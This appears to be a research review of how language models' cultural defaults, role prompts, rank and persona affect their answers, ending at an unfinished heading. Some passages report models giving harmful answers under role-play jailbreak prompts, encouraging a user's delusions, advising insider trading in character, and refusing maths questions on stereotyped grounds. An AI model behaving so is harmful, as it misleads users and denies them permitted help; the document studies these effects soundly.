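The researchers then told the models that they had been born in and lived in a particular country. This reduced GPT-4o's average distance from the countries from 2.42 to 1.57. It brought GPT-4o closer to 71.0% of the countries, GPT-4 closer to 77.6%, and GPT-4-turbo closer to 81.3%. The prompt helped most where a model's default was far from the country. For example, GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

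But the prompt increased the distance from Finland from 0.20 to 2.43 and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. GPT-4o's answers had almost exactly matched Finland's, and the prompt must have moved them at least 2.2 units. The model may have caricatured a Finn instead of giving ordinary Finnish answers, though the distances alone can't show this.

The share of countries helped is also a poor measure of how well the prompt works. A model that starts 0.20 units from Finland has almost no room to improve, and any noticeable movement will probably make it worse. Failures like this one therefore occur partly because the default happened to be close to the country already. Taiwan is a clearer failure, because GPT-4o started 2.40 units away and ended 3.94 away.

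### Whether the default is stable

Newer models still lean towards self-expression. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, March 2026) repeated the test on five open models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. When the prompt named no country, all five landed close together on the self-expression side.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models, including some from China. Ten answered enough questions to be given a position, and all ten were more self-expressive than average. Their scores ranged from 0.88 to 6.05 on the horizontal axis, which measures self-expression. On the vertical axis, which measures how secular or traditional the answers are, they ranged from −1.72 to 3.96, so the models as a group were neither secular nor traditional.

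The tone of the prompt can also change a model's answers. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote neutral, friendly and combative versions of the instructions and kept the questions the same. The change in tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, more than GPT-4o's average distance from the 107 countries after the country prompt. It moved Qwen2.5 3B by no more than 0.11.

They summarized this instability with a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

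(variation between random seeds + variation between wordings) / variation between models.

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, which is a good reason to distrust claims that one model is more Swedish than another. It is weaker evidence against a shared default, because the ratio also rises when the models give similar answers. A question can have a low typical ratio even when one model is unstable. For example, when asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, four of the models always gave the maximum answer of 10, which kept the typical ratio low, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer in 25 of 29 other wordings.

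Those maximum scores suggest that the models weren't predicting an average person's answer. A country's average is unlikely to be 10, because nearly every respondent would have to choose the highest score. The assistant persona's own approval probably affected the answers, even though the prompt described an average human being.

Refusals also kept two models off the map. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion under every wording, and AceGPT, a model developed for Arabic speakers, refused the question about national pride. These questions do much to distinguish countries, so safety training can remove the answers that researchers most need.

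The order of questions and options can also change the results. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), Google's Gemini answered a media survey as 1,141 invented Koreans. Putting the questions in random order raised its average scores on five-point scales by 0.05 to 0.30. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that answers to international opinion questions varied greatly when the researchers reversed the order of the options or changed the response format.

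Asking models for percentages may give steadier answers. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, had models estimate what share of a population would choose each option. They cite an earlier study in which estimates from the original and altered prompts had correlations above 0.96. Asking for percentages also avoids comparing a single answer with an average.

Their prompt without a country mentioned only "a population of adults". With this prompt, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus were 0.49 to 0.62 units from the 40 countries in the study. The map had a smaller scale than the one Tao and colleagues used. The average country was 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always gave the world average would have done better. The models' default answers are therefore skewed even when researchers ask for a prediction rather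 than an opinion.

### Other languages

If the default came only from English prompts, translating the questions should remove it. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that models expressed fairly consistent values within one language but could answer the same question differently in English and Chinese. Such differences don't mean that the answers in each language fit the people who speak it.

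Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, compared six models' answers with survey results from the United States and China, using prompts in English and Chinese. The survey, developed by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, scores a culture from 0 to 100 on six dimensions, such as individualism. To measure how far a model was from a country, they added up the differences between their scores on the six dimensions.

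When the prompt was in English and named no country, DeepSeek-V3's answers were 68.5 points from those of the United States, and GPT-5's were 76.75 points away. Chinese prompts and an instruction to answer as a person from China didn't bring either model close to the Chinese results. DeepSeek-V3 was developed in China, but its answers were closer to the United States than to China in every condition, which suggests that a developer's location doesn't determine a model's default. GPT-4.1 adapted more easily, and its answers were 89.25 points from China's when the questions were in Chinese.

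Across all six models, naming China in an English prompt reduced the distance from China by 29.8%, compared with 15.2% for switching the prompt to Chinese. But each condition had only 20 simulated respondents, and because the study compared only two countries, it can't show whether a model resembles the United States more than, say, Britain. GPT-4 was an exception to the general pattern, since its default was closer to China.

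A much larger study in September 2026 found modest gains from local languages. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The participants had rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as flirting or reading a newspaper, were in ten situations.

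The researchers repeated 30 of the 150 scenarios in the local languages of 16 societies, using the survey's own translations. The models' estimates became slightly more accurate but still understated the differences between societies. Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a useful check because participants in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

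Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. In three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and in the fourth the United States came second. But when the researchers compared the same ratings with the real survey results, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th in closeness. The models seem to default to a somewhat inaccurate estimate of American norms.

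### How much a country's name changes

Country prompts have also helped newer models, though by very different amounts. In the table, the distances for GPT-4o come from Tao and colleagues. The rest come from Eren and colleagues, who used a simpler prompt that told the model it was a citizen of the country. The last column shows the results after software rewrote that instruction.

| Model | No country | Country prompt | Reduction | Rewritten instruction |
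|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% | 1.36 |

The software, DSPy, has a language model propose new instructions, measures how closely the answers each one produces match the survey results, and keeps the best ones. Eren and colleagues optimized the instructions on 80% of the countries and tested them on the rest. The figures in the table are from their most successful setup, which improved on the handwritten prompt for four of the five models.

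Llama 4's distance fell from 2.01 to 0.82 on countries the software had not used for optimization. The model had evidently learned more about these countries than the simple prompt brought out. But some of the improvement might have nothing to do with culture. For example, an instruction that led a model to avoid extreme answers could bring it closer to many country averages at once. Testing the rewritten instruction with the wrong country's name would show how much of the gain depends on the country.

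Asking for percentages gave better results still. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, naming the country reduced the distance by about 61% to 71%, to between 0.153 and 0.238 units. The models were newer than those in the table and the task was different, so it isn't clear which change accounts for the improvement. Accuracy varied more between countries than between models. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia.

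These results are much better than those for everyday norms. Eriksson and colleagues always named the society in their main test, yet the models' estimates differed between societies, on average, less than half as much as the survey results did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between the estimates and the survey results was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing, flirting and other behaviours that people tend to call vulgar, perhaps because people write about those differences more openly.

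Differences between the surveys probably explain much of why a model can place a country accurately on the map but predict poorly how its people judge ordinary behaviour. Researchers have published and discussed World Values Survey results for decades, so a model's training data may include statements that Jordanians are religious and Swedes are not. Hardly anyone has written about how acceptable it is to read a newspaper in different situations in Jordan. Each position on the map also combines answers to several questions, so some errors can cancel out.

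Even on the familiar survey, naming a country in the prompt produces slightly outdated answers. Daryani and colleagues compared the models' answers with several waves of the survey and found that the best match was on average 4.5 to 7.0 years older than the latest wave. Adding the year of the latest wave to the prompt made almost no difference. When prompts named earlier years as well, the models usually moved a country in the right general direction, but most of the countries had moved the same way, towards secular and self-expression values. Six countries, including Japan and Indonesia, had clearly reversed direction, and the models reproduced the reversal in only 4 of 24 cases.

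### One person's answers as demonstrations

Naming a person's country in a prompt gives a model little information about that person. For example, if a Jordanian woman answers in the survey that God is unimportant to her and that she has signed several petitions, a model would make wrong predictions about her from the word "Jordan" and better ones from those two answers.

To use those answers, a model needs what Sorensen and colleagues call in-context steerability. This woman's answers have to replace what the model would otherwise predict for Jordanians, whereas a country's name only brings out what it has already learned. Sorensen and colleagues tested this with real respondents. Each prompt described the task and listed up to 21 questions with one person's answers, and the model predicted that person's next answer.

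Instruction tuning often weakens this ability. Of the 76 comparisons, accuracy fell in 35, rose in 7 and showed no significant change in 33. The paper doesn't account for the remaining one. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches.

The World Values Survey results show that accuracy alone does not fully measure a model's performance. The table includes the researchers' own method, Spectrum Tuning. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability a model assigns to its answers and how often they are right, with 0 as the ideal.

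| Model | Version | Accuracy | Loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Base | 42.1% | 1.50 | 0.015 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.4% | 4.10 | 0.223 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 42.6% | 1.36 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3 14B | Base | 41.1% | 1.74 | 0.020 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 40.6% | 4.35 | 0.191 |
| | Spectrum-tuned | 44.3% | 1.48 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 41.6% | 1.57 | 0.012 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 39.4% | 1.76 | 0.024 |
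| | Spectrum-tuned | 41.7% | 1.42 | 0.005 |

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the person's real answer. For base Gemma, a loss of 1.50 corresponds to a typical p of e^(−1.50), or about 22%. For tuned Gemma, a loss of 4.10 corresponds to less than 2%, about the same as guessing evenly among 60 options. Tuned Gemma still chose the right answer 40.4% of the time, so it must have given some of the real answers extremely low probabilities when it was wrong.

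This looks more like overconfidence than a failure to use the person's answers. In the log-odds formula of Bigelow and colleagues, a stronger prior adds a constant in favour of the default, so the model needs more evidence before it changes its answer. Overconfidence instead multiplies the sum of prior and evidence. A probability of 60% might become 88%, but the log-odds still reach zero at the same point, so the model changes its answer after the same number of examples. Its accuracy stays the same while its loss rises, which is close to what happened to Gemma and Qwen.

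Llama doesn't follow this pattern. Its accuracy fell by 2.2 points, the most of the three models, but its loss rose only slightly. Tuning can apparently harm a model's choices and its confidence separately, by amounts that depend on the model.

The table also doesn't show how much the models learned from the earlier answers. A model that ignored them and always predicted the most common answer might be right about 40% of the time too, and the reported accuracy is an average over different numbers of earlier answers. Comparing accuracy after one answer with accuracy after 21 would show whether the models were learning about the person. If softening the tuned model's probabilities by a fixed factor reduced its loss to the base model's level, that would suggest most of its extra loss came from overconfidence.

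Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: strong priors, too much training on tasks with a single right answer, and overfitting to particular benchmarks during tuning. They leave testing these to later work. The flipped-label results for Flan-PaLM suggest strong priors, but too much training on single right answers explains the survey results for Gemma and Qwen at least as well as strong priors do. A model that has learned to give one right answer will be too confident when people disagree, even if it has no strong prior about what they think.

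### Training a model to expect disagreement

Spectrum Tuning is meant to correct this by training base models on data where many answers are valid. The data covers more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including poems, random numbers, people's opinions and their preferences between chatbot replies. Each training text contains a description of the task, followed by examples in random order from one source, often a single person. The model is trained to predict only the outputs, not the questions. In 20% of the texts, the description is missing and the model has to infer the task from the examples.

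The first output in a text teaches the model what to expect by default. Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question. A model that gives yes a probability q has an average loss of

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q is 0.7. At that point the loss is about 0.61, compared with 1.39 if the model gives yes a probability of 0.99. Training therefore rewards the model for matching the real split of opinion. The later outputs reward it for adjusting its predictions to the person, because it has already seen some of that person's answers.

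The training and test tasks came from separate sources, so the World Values Survey was new to the models. But the training data included other people's opinions, so predicting an individual's answers wasn't a new kind of task.

Spectrum-tuned models had a lower loss than base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in only three and fell in two. The method thus mainly improves the calibration of the models' probabilities, since the base models were already nearly as good at picking the right answer. A control experiment suggests that some of the improvement comes from the training format. Training base models in the same format on a small set of ordinary ability tasks lowered the loss on the steerability tests almost as much as training them on an equally small set of the new data.

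The choice of training data mattered more for the spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues compared the models' probabilities with the distribution of human answers to international opinion questions, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. Base Gemma scored 0.094, instruction-tuned Gemma 0.270 and Spectrum-tuned Gemma 0.077. In another test, each model gave 100 responses to tasks with many valid answers. Instruction-tuned Gemma produced about 6 different valid responses on average, and the Spectrum-tuned version about 40. Training on the small set of ability tasks improved both results much less than training on the same amount of the new data.

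So an instruction-tuned model's default can misrepresent a population in two ways. The models on the cultural map had the wrong average and also left out much of the disagreement around it. A country prompt may correct the average without restoring the disagreement. For a researcher who uses a model to simulate a thousand Jordanian respondents, the missing disagreement could be the more serious problem, because the simulated respondents can have the right average even if they are nearly identical.

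Models trained with Spectrum Tuning generally did worse on ordinary tests than instruction-tuned models, though about as well as the base models, and they often ignored requests for a particular length. The experiments used models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method would work as well on frontier models.

In one variation, the researchers applied Spectrum tuning to instruction-tuned models instead of base models. Before this training, the instruction-tuned models had 2.62 times the loss of the standard Spectrum-tuned models on the multiple-choice tests. Afterward, they had 1.08 times the loss and slightly higher accuracy than the standard models. Instruction tuning had therefore probably not erased the models' ability to learn about a person from examples, since about 39,000 training texts were enough to restore it.

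## Role prompts, rank and the assistant persona

A country's name in a prompt indicates whose opinions the model should predict, while a role prompt specifies who the model is and sometimes also who is talking to it. Most role prompts are only a sentence or two, so the model has to fill in the rest from its training. "You are a lawyer speaking to a judge" doesn't specify how lawyers address judges, how often they defer to them, or how well they do arithmetic, but the model's answers may depend on all three.

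### Abilities that come with an identity

Early chat models filled in some of these details with crude stereotypes. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) assigned 19 identities, such as "an Asian person" and "a lifelong Republican", to four models (two versions of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 70B) and had them answer questions from 24 datasets on subjects including maths, law, medicine and programming.

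When the researchers asked ChatGPT-3.5 directly, it denied that a physical disability affects mathematical ability. But when the system prompt told it to be a physically disabled person, it often declined maths questions, giving the disability as the reason. Its scores were 33% lower on average than when it played an able-bodied person. When it played a religious person, it claimed not to know enough physics to answer, and its score on college chemistry was 69% lower than when it played "a human".

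Refusals made up 58% of the errors for the physically disabled identity and 49% for the religious one, but less than 11% for identities based on race, gender or politics. The model also made more mistakes on questions it did answer. On college maths, it scored 39% lower as a Trump supporter than as an Obama supporter, even when the researchers counted only questions that it had answered in both roles. (That comparison used one prompt wording and one run.)

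The wording of the prompts partly explains these errors. One prompt included an instruction to mirror the "knowledge and abilities" of the identity, and the other two included instructions to stay true to the role. A model that associated an identity with wrong answers was therefore following instructions when it gave them, so the experiment measures stereotypes better than it measures lost ability. Playing "a human" made no significant difference compared with no role, so role-play in general doesn't explain the errors.

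Gupta and colleagues tried telling the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, and to treat the person as being as competent as any other human, but none of these instructions helped much. Adding a profession did help, so that the model played "a physically disabled historian" when it answered history questions. This probably worked because the word "historian" implies competence, which can outweigh the stereotype about disability, whereas an instruction to avoid stereotypes doesn't supply a competing expectation.

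### Identities in newer models

GPT-4-Turbo, the most capable of the four models, showed bias for 42% of the identities, compared with at least 80% for the others. Later models still respond to assigned identities, but their errors are harder to explain as stereotypes.

*From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (Cao, Sun and Yue, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B on multi-step tasks such as household chores in a simulated home, online shopping and a card game. The largest changes came in the card game, where DeepSeek's win rate fell from 71.2% with no assigned identity to 45.0% when it was assigned the identity "from Africa".

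The rest of the results don't fit a shared stereotype about who is good at strategy. Qwen3 did worst in the card game as a White person (37.9%, down from 61.7%), and GPT-4o-mini's lowest score among the race and origin identities was for "from America". A Christian identity greatly lowered DeepSeek's score and slightly raised GPT-4o-mini's. In the household tasks, DeepSeek did at least as well with each of the six race and origin identities as without one.

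Some of these changes are probably noise. Cao and colleagues report no significance tests. The household scores move in steps of two points, which suggests about 50 tasks, so a four-point change would be a difference of two tasks. The comparison also lacks a neutral identity. The prompts with an identity began with an exchange in which the model accepted its role, and the baseline prompts did not. That exchange could have affected the card game results whatever identity it contained.

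Results from conversations between models make this more plausible. *From Single to Societal* (2025) measured how firmly agents kept to their initial answers while solving a problem together. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 59.2% with no identity and between 41.7% and 51.9% with nine gender and race identities. Since all nine lowered the score, having any identity may matter more than which one. But DeepSeek-V3 kept to its initial answers slightly more under every identity, so the direction of the effect depends on the model.

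Giving models a demographic identity did little to improve their hate-speech labelling. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) compared the best-performing identities with no identity in several recent models, including Qwen3-32B, and found only slight differences, for example 76.7% accuracy against 75.2%. The comparison leaves out the identities that performed worst, so it doesn't rule out that some identities reduce accuracy.

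A prompt can describe the user instead of the model. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), descriptions of the user mostly affected the language and style of a model's replies to programming questions. But they also made the code harder to maintain, especially for junior programmers and for Brazilian and Spanish users. One possible reason is that the models wrote longer, more explanatory code for users they treated as beginners, which was a reasonable way to help them but made the code worse.

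### Speaking to a superior

Some roles also imply a relationship. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether models that play people of unequal rank behave as people do. They used 14 pairs of roles, including judge and lawyer, principal and teacher, and head chef and sous chef. Human raters agreed that nearly all the pairs were unequal in status. The researchers added short descriptions of the characters, such as a history teacher who sympathizes with the Whig party. One model played both people in each conversation.

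In studies of small groups, leaders say "we" more and "I" less than other members do. The GPT models reproduced this. When GPT-4.1 played the higher-ranked speaker, "we", "us" and "our" made up 3.66% of its words, compared with 2.94% for the lower-ranked speaker. For "I", "me" and "my", the figures were 1.66% and 2.32%. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern, the two Llama models showed a much weaker one, and Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-3 Medium showed none. The ordinary prompts didn't mention pronouns, and it's unlikely that anyone deliberately trained GPT-4.1 to use them this way. It probably learned the pattern from text written by people.

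The results on whether speakers adapt to each other's style are harder to interpret. The researchers counted eight kinds of words, such as articles and prepositions. Suppose pronouns make up 1% of a principal's words when talking to other principals and 4% of a teacher's words when talking to other teachers. When the two talk to each other, the principal counts as adapting if their pronoun rate is closer to 4%, and the teacher does if theirs is closer to 1%. The open models adapted on about 6 to 7 of the eight kinds of words, and the GPT models on about 4. Lower-ranked speakers adapted slightly more, but the difference wasn't significant.

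Vijjini and colleagues conclude that the GPT models adapt less, but the scores don't show this. If both speakers settled on the same pronoun rate, say 3%, the principal would count as adapting and the teacher would not. Two speakers with identical styles would score 4 on average, as the GPT models did. A score of 4 could also mean that the roles had no distinct styles to begin with. For both speakers to score 7, the principal would have to use more pronouns than the teacher on most such measures, which would mean they had swapped styles instead of converging.

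### Persuasion by rank

To test persuasion, the researchers took the first two turns from existing dialogues in which one person tries to convince another, on subjects such as space exploration or school funding. The model continued each conversation in both roles, with the higher-ranked person as the persuader in one version and the lower-ranked person in the other. GPT-5 classified whether the listener was at least partly convinced, and its labels matched those of human judges about 80% of the time.

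The table shows how often the persuader succeeded. In the last two columns, the prompt defined authority bias and told the model to aim for "No" degree of it.

| Model | Lower-ranked persuader | Higher-ranked persuader | Lower-ranked, "No" bias | Higher-ranked, "No" bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 15.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 19.4% | 23.8% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 14.3% | 20.1% |
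| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 13.9% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 1.9% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

Higher-ranked persuaders did better in all six models. This consistency is more convincing than any single gap, because the researchers describe only ten conversations for each pair of roles, so a six-point gap in one model could easily be chance.

Deference may explain only part of the gap. After the opening turns, the model also wrote the persuader's arguments, and it may have written more confident ones for a judge than for a lawyer. Giving the listener identical arguments from both ranks would separate the two explanations. Both effects could come from the same prior about how people of different rank talk, but only the listener's deference is authority bias.

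Vijjini and colleagues also report that rank affects larger models less. Within the Qwen family, the gap was 4.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.8 at 72 billion, and it shrank slightly in Mistral models too. The evidence from Llama is unreliable because the paper reports conflicting figures. The 70B model's success rate for higher-ranked persuaders is 18.5% in the main results, but an appendix lists it as 22.5% early in the conversation and 20.9% at the end. With the appendix figures, its gap is nearly as large as the 8B model's.

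Rank also affected compliance with unsafe requests, Burton reported in the Science News article *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (2026).

The effects of rank weakened little over 15 turns of conversation, although the researchers describe them as strongest early on. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the persuasion gap fell from 5.9 points at turn 5 to 5.1 at turn 15, but persuasion also became less common for both ranks. Higher-ranked persuaders succeeded about 24% more often at turn 5 and 22% more often at turn 15. In Llama 3.1 8B this relative advantage stayed at 30%, and in GPT-5 at 18% to 19%. The pronoun results are mixed, since GPT-5's gap in "I" narrowed while its gap in "we" widened.

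### An instruction to ignore rank

The instruction against authority bias almost eliminated the gap in the GPT models, which Vijjini and colleagues call more controllable. But it did so because the models almost stopped accepting arguments from anyone. A listener without authority bias should still accept a good argument, as readily from a lawyer as from a judge. GPT-5 accepted about one in six arguments from lower-ranked speakers before the instruction and fewer than one in fifty after it. It may have treated the instruction as a warning against being persuaded at all.

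In the open models, success rates fell by about 3 to 7 points, and most of the gap remained. The split is between GPT and open models rather than large and small ones, since Llama 3.1 70B changed less than the 8B version. Asking for a "High" degree of authority bias didn't noticeably increase the gap in any model, so the models weren't simply adjusting their deference to the level requested.

A similar instruction about pronouns failed in the GPT models. When the prompt asked for no difference in pronoun use, GPT-4.1's gap in the use of "we" grew from 0.72 to 1.13 percentage points. People can't easily count their pronouns while talking, though they can decide not to defer to a judge, and the same may be true of a model that writes one word at a time.

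### The Assistant Axis

A model playing a lawyer may remain an assistant to some degree. Lu and colleagues developed a way to measure how far a role moves a model from its default character, using three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

They began with 275 roles, from reviewers and consultants to ghosts and a whale. Each model answered 240 questions in each role, under five different system prompts, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. Another model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest. They did the same for answers the models gave as themselves. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

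axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across the fully played roles.

This direction closely matches the main way the roles differ. In all three models, consultants, reviewers and similar roles lie near the Assistant, while bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie far from it.

Roles near the Assistant often leave the model's identity intact. When prompted to be a lawyer or a software debugger, the models typically offered legal or technical help while still describing themselves as language models. Steering them away from the Assistant changed this. When asked about its origins in the role of an economist, Qwen normally named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it, but after steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. An ordinary professional role prompt may therefore add knowledge and manners to the Assistant without replacing it.

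The axis measures distance from the Assistant but not what kind of character has taken its place. An angel and a demon are about equally far away, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance correlated only moderately with harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52).

### Conversations that move a model

A model can also leave the Assistant region when nobody has given it a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind and up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but all three moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

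Lu and colleagues call the movement "persona drift", but the models seem to respond mainly to the kind of conversation they are in at that moment, rather than gradually losing character. The content of the user's latest message predicted much of where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect prediction), but little of the change from the previous reply. Each message also depends on what came before, however. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience, and requests for a particular literary voice moved them away.

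To limit the movement, the researchers changed the activations whenever they fell below a set point on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here h is the activation, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which moves the position up to 5. If the position is 8, nothing changes. The researchers set τ near the Assistant's typical position and applied the limit in several layers at once.

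They tested this on prompts that assign the model a role to get harmful answers. These prompts succeeded at least 65% of the time in the unmodified models. The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction-following and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, the unmodified Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, but it gave more cautious answers with the limit.

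The researchers used these same tests to choose the best of many settings, so the result may be somewhat worse on new tests. None of the three models was a frontier model, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off. The users were simulated, although human readers checked that the conversations looked natural.

Limiting the movement did not stop role-play. Qwen still played an information broker who helps with insider trading, but it suggested legal alternatives or refused. The limit restored some of the Assistant's values, which suggests that a model can combine them with a role.

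### When the system prompt is wrong about the user

In the rank experiments, nothing in the conversation contradicted the roles. In practice, a system prompt might describe the user as a young child when the user is plainly an adult who wants to discuss a pension. The model then has two conflicting sources of context, the system prompt's description and the growing evidence from the user's messages.

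A small exploratory experiment tested conflicts of this kind. Its 16 scenarios included an adult described as a child and an expert described as a novice. The simulated users were meant to reveal the truth only indirectly. Llama 3.3 70B adapted little or not at all. DeepSeek V4 Pro was less consistent. In one conversation, its reasoning identified the user as an adult facing a complicated financial decision, but it decided to keep explaining things as if to a child. In others, it treated the description as wrong and changed its replies, mostly when the mismatch concerned expertise rather than age or command of English.

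These results are illustrations more than measurements. Llama ran each scenario only twice, the second time with an added instruction to adapt to the user, and DeepSeek completed only seven scenarios, once each. Other models played the users and scored the results, and they often confused indirect clues with explicit requests. That may explain why the results differed for expertise and age, because an expert naturally asks for advanced information, and a model can provide it without changing its assumptions about the user.

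Keeping to the system prompt isn't necessarily a mistake. A developer who builds a service for children may want simple, safe replies whoever the user seems to be. The prompts also combined a claim about the user with an instruction on how to talk, so a model could stop treating the claim as true and still follow the instruction. DeepSeek seems to have done this in its reasoning about the financial decision. A model's style of reply can't show whether it still treats the claim as true, but asking it separately to estimate the user's age would.

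### Which prior a role prompt brings

A role prompt seems mostly to call up expectations that the model already has. The words "a religious person" contain no information about chemistry, so ChatGPT-3.5 must have learned to connect the two in training. Similarly, the words "principal" and "teacher" don't indicate which person should say "we".

These expectations can override part of the prompt. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models sometimes gave the stereotypical attitude of a demographic group instead of the position the prompt asked for. A model asked to play an unusual member of a group may therefore play a typical one.

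Models also seem to have trouble combining identities. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026), models answered survey questions as people with two demographic attributes. In about 75% to 83% of comparisons, these answers most closely matched the answers for one of the attributes alone. This held across five model families and several ways of asking, even when the prompt told the models to integrate both identities. Some of this could be accurate, since one attribute may matter much more than another among real people. But such a strong tendency suggests that the models often retrieve a familiar type instead of working out what the combination implies.

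Whether these types come from pretraining is less certain. The best evidence is for characters close to the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from tuned models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. When the base models completed the phrase "My job is to", steering towards the Assistant made them describe supportive professions such as therapist and consultant more often. The base models evidently had these helpful human types before tuning, as the persona selection model would predict.

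The evidence on rank is indirect. Vijjini and colleagues found similar persuasion gaps in models before and after preference training, and infer that the effect comes mainly from pretraining. But all of these models had already gone through instruction tuning, which could also be responsible. Testing a base model could settle the question fairly easily, because it can continue a dialogue between a judge and a lawyer without following instructions.

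The new role also only partly replaces the old default. In the insider-trading conversation, with no limit on its activations, Qwen at first gave unethical advice in character. The user then asked several ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should research investments, and Qwen's activations moved back towards the Assistant. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs, even though the prompt assigning the role was still in the conversation.

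## Repeated games and conventions that form between models

In a repeated game, the model gets a record of what the other player has done instead of the description a role prompt would give. Its first move comes from its prior, and its later moves show how much weight the record has relative to that prior. The trust game and the fishery also worked this way, but Kumar and colleagues had first given the players a prior.

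*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 144 two-player games, each with two options per player and ten rounds. The prompt described the payoffs and listed the earlier rounds, and the model gave its next choice as a single letter. GPT-4 did best overall, with 85% of the points it could have earned under ideal conditions. It scored 87% on games like the prisoner's dilemma and 80% on games where both players want to choose the same option but disagree on which one. The researchers then examined one game of each kind more closely.

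### One defection

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. The first number in each cell is the player's points and the second is the partner's.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Player defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the partner does, but two defectors earn 5 each and two cooperators earn 8 each. If both players know which round is the last, a purely selfish player defects in it. The choice in the second-to-last round then can't change what happens in the last, so the player defects there too, and by backward induction in every earlier round.

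Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated at first, then defected for the rest of the game. Changing the order of the options, their labels or the cover story made little difference.

The researchers call this play unforgiving, but it was also the highest-scoring response to this partner. GPT-4 scored nothing in the first round and 10 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. Forgiving the partner would have lowered GPT-4's total to 72 and raised the partner's from 10 to 82, but the partner had no way to retaliate.

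GPT-4 may have distrusted the partner or exploited it. In another version of the prompt, the researchers told GPT-4 that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, and GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. Since the prompt ruled out further defections, this looks like exploitation.

Yet when told that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started to cooperate again after the defection. This is odd if GPT-4 was only maximizing its points, because a partner who defects by mistake is just as easy to exploit. The sentence about mistakes comes from research on forgiveness in people, and it may have cued GPT-4 to forgive. Saying that the partner "sometimes chooses at random" would be a useful control, since it gives similar information without suggesting an excuse.

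### A partner who takes turns

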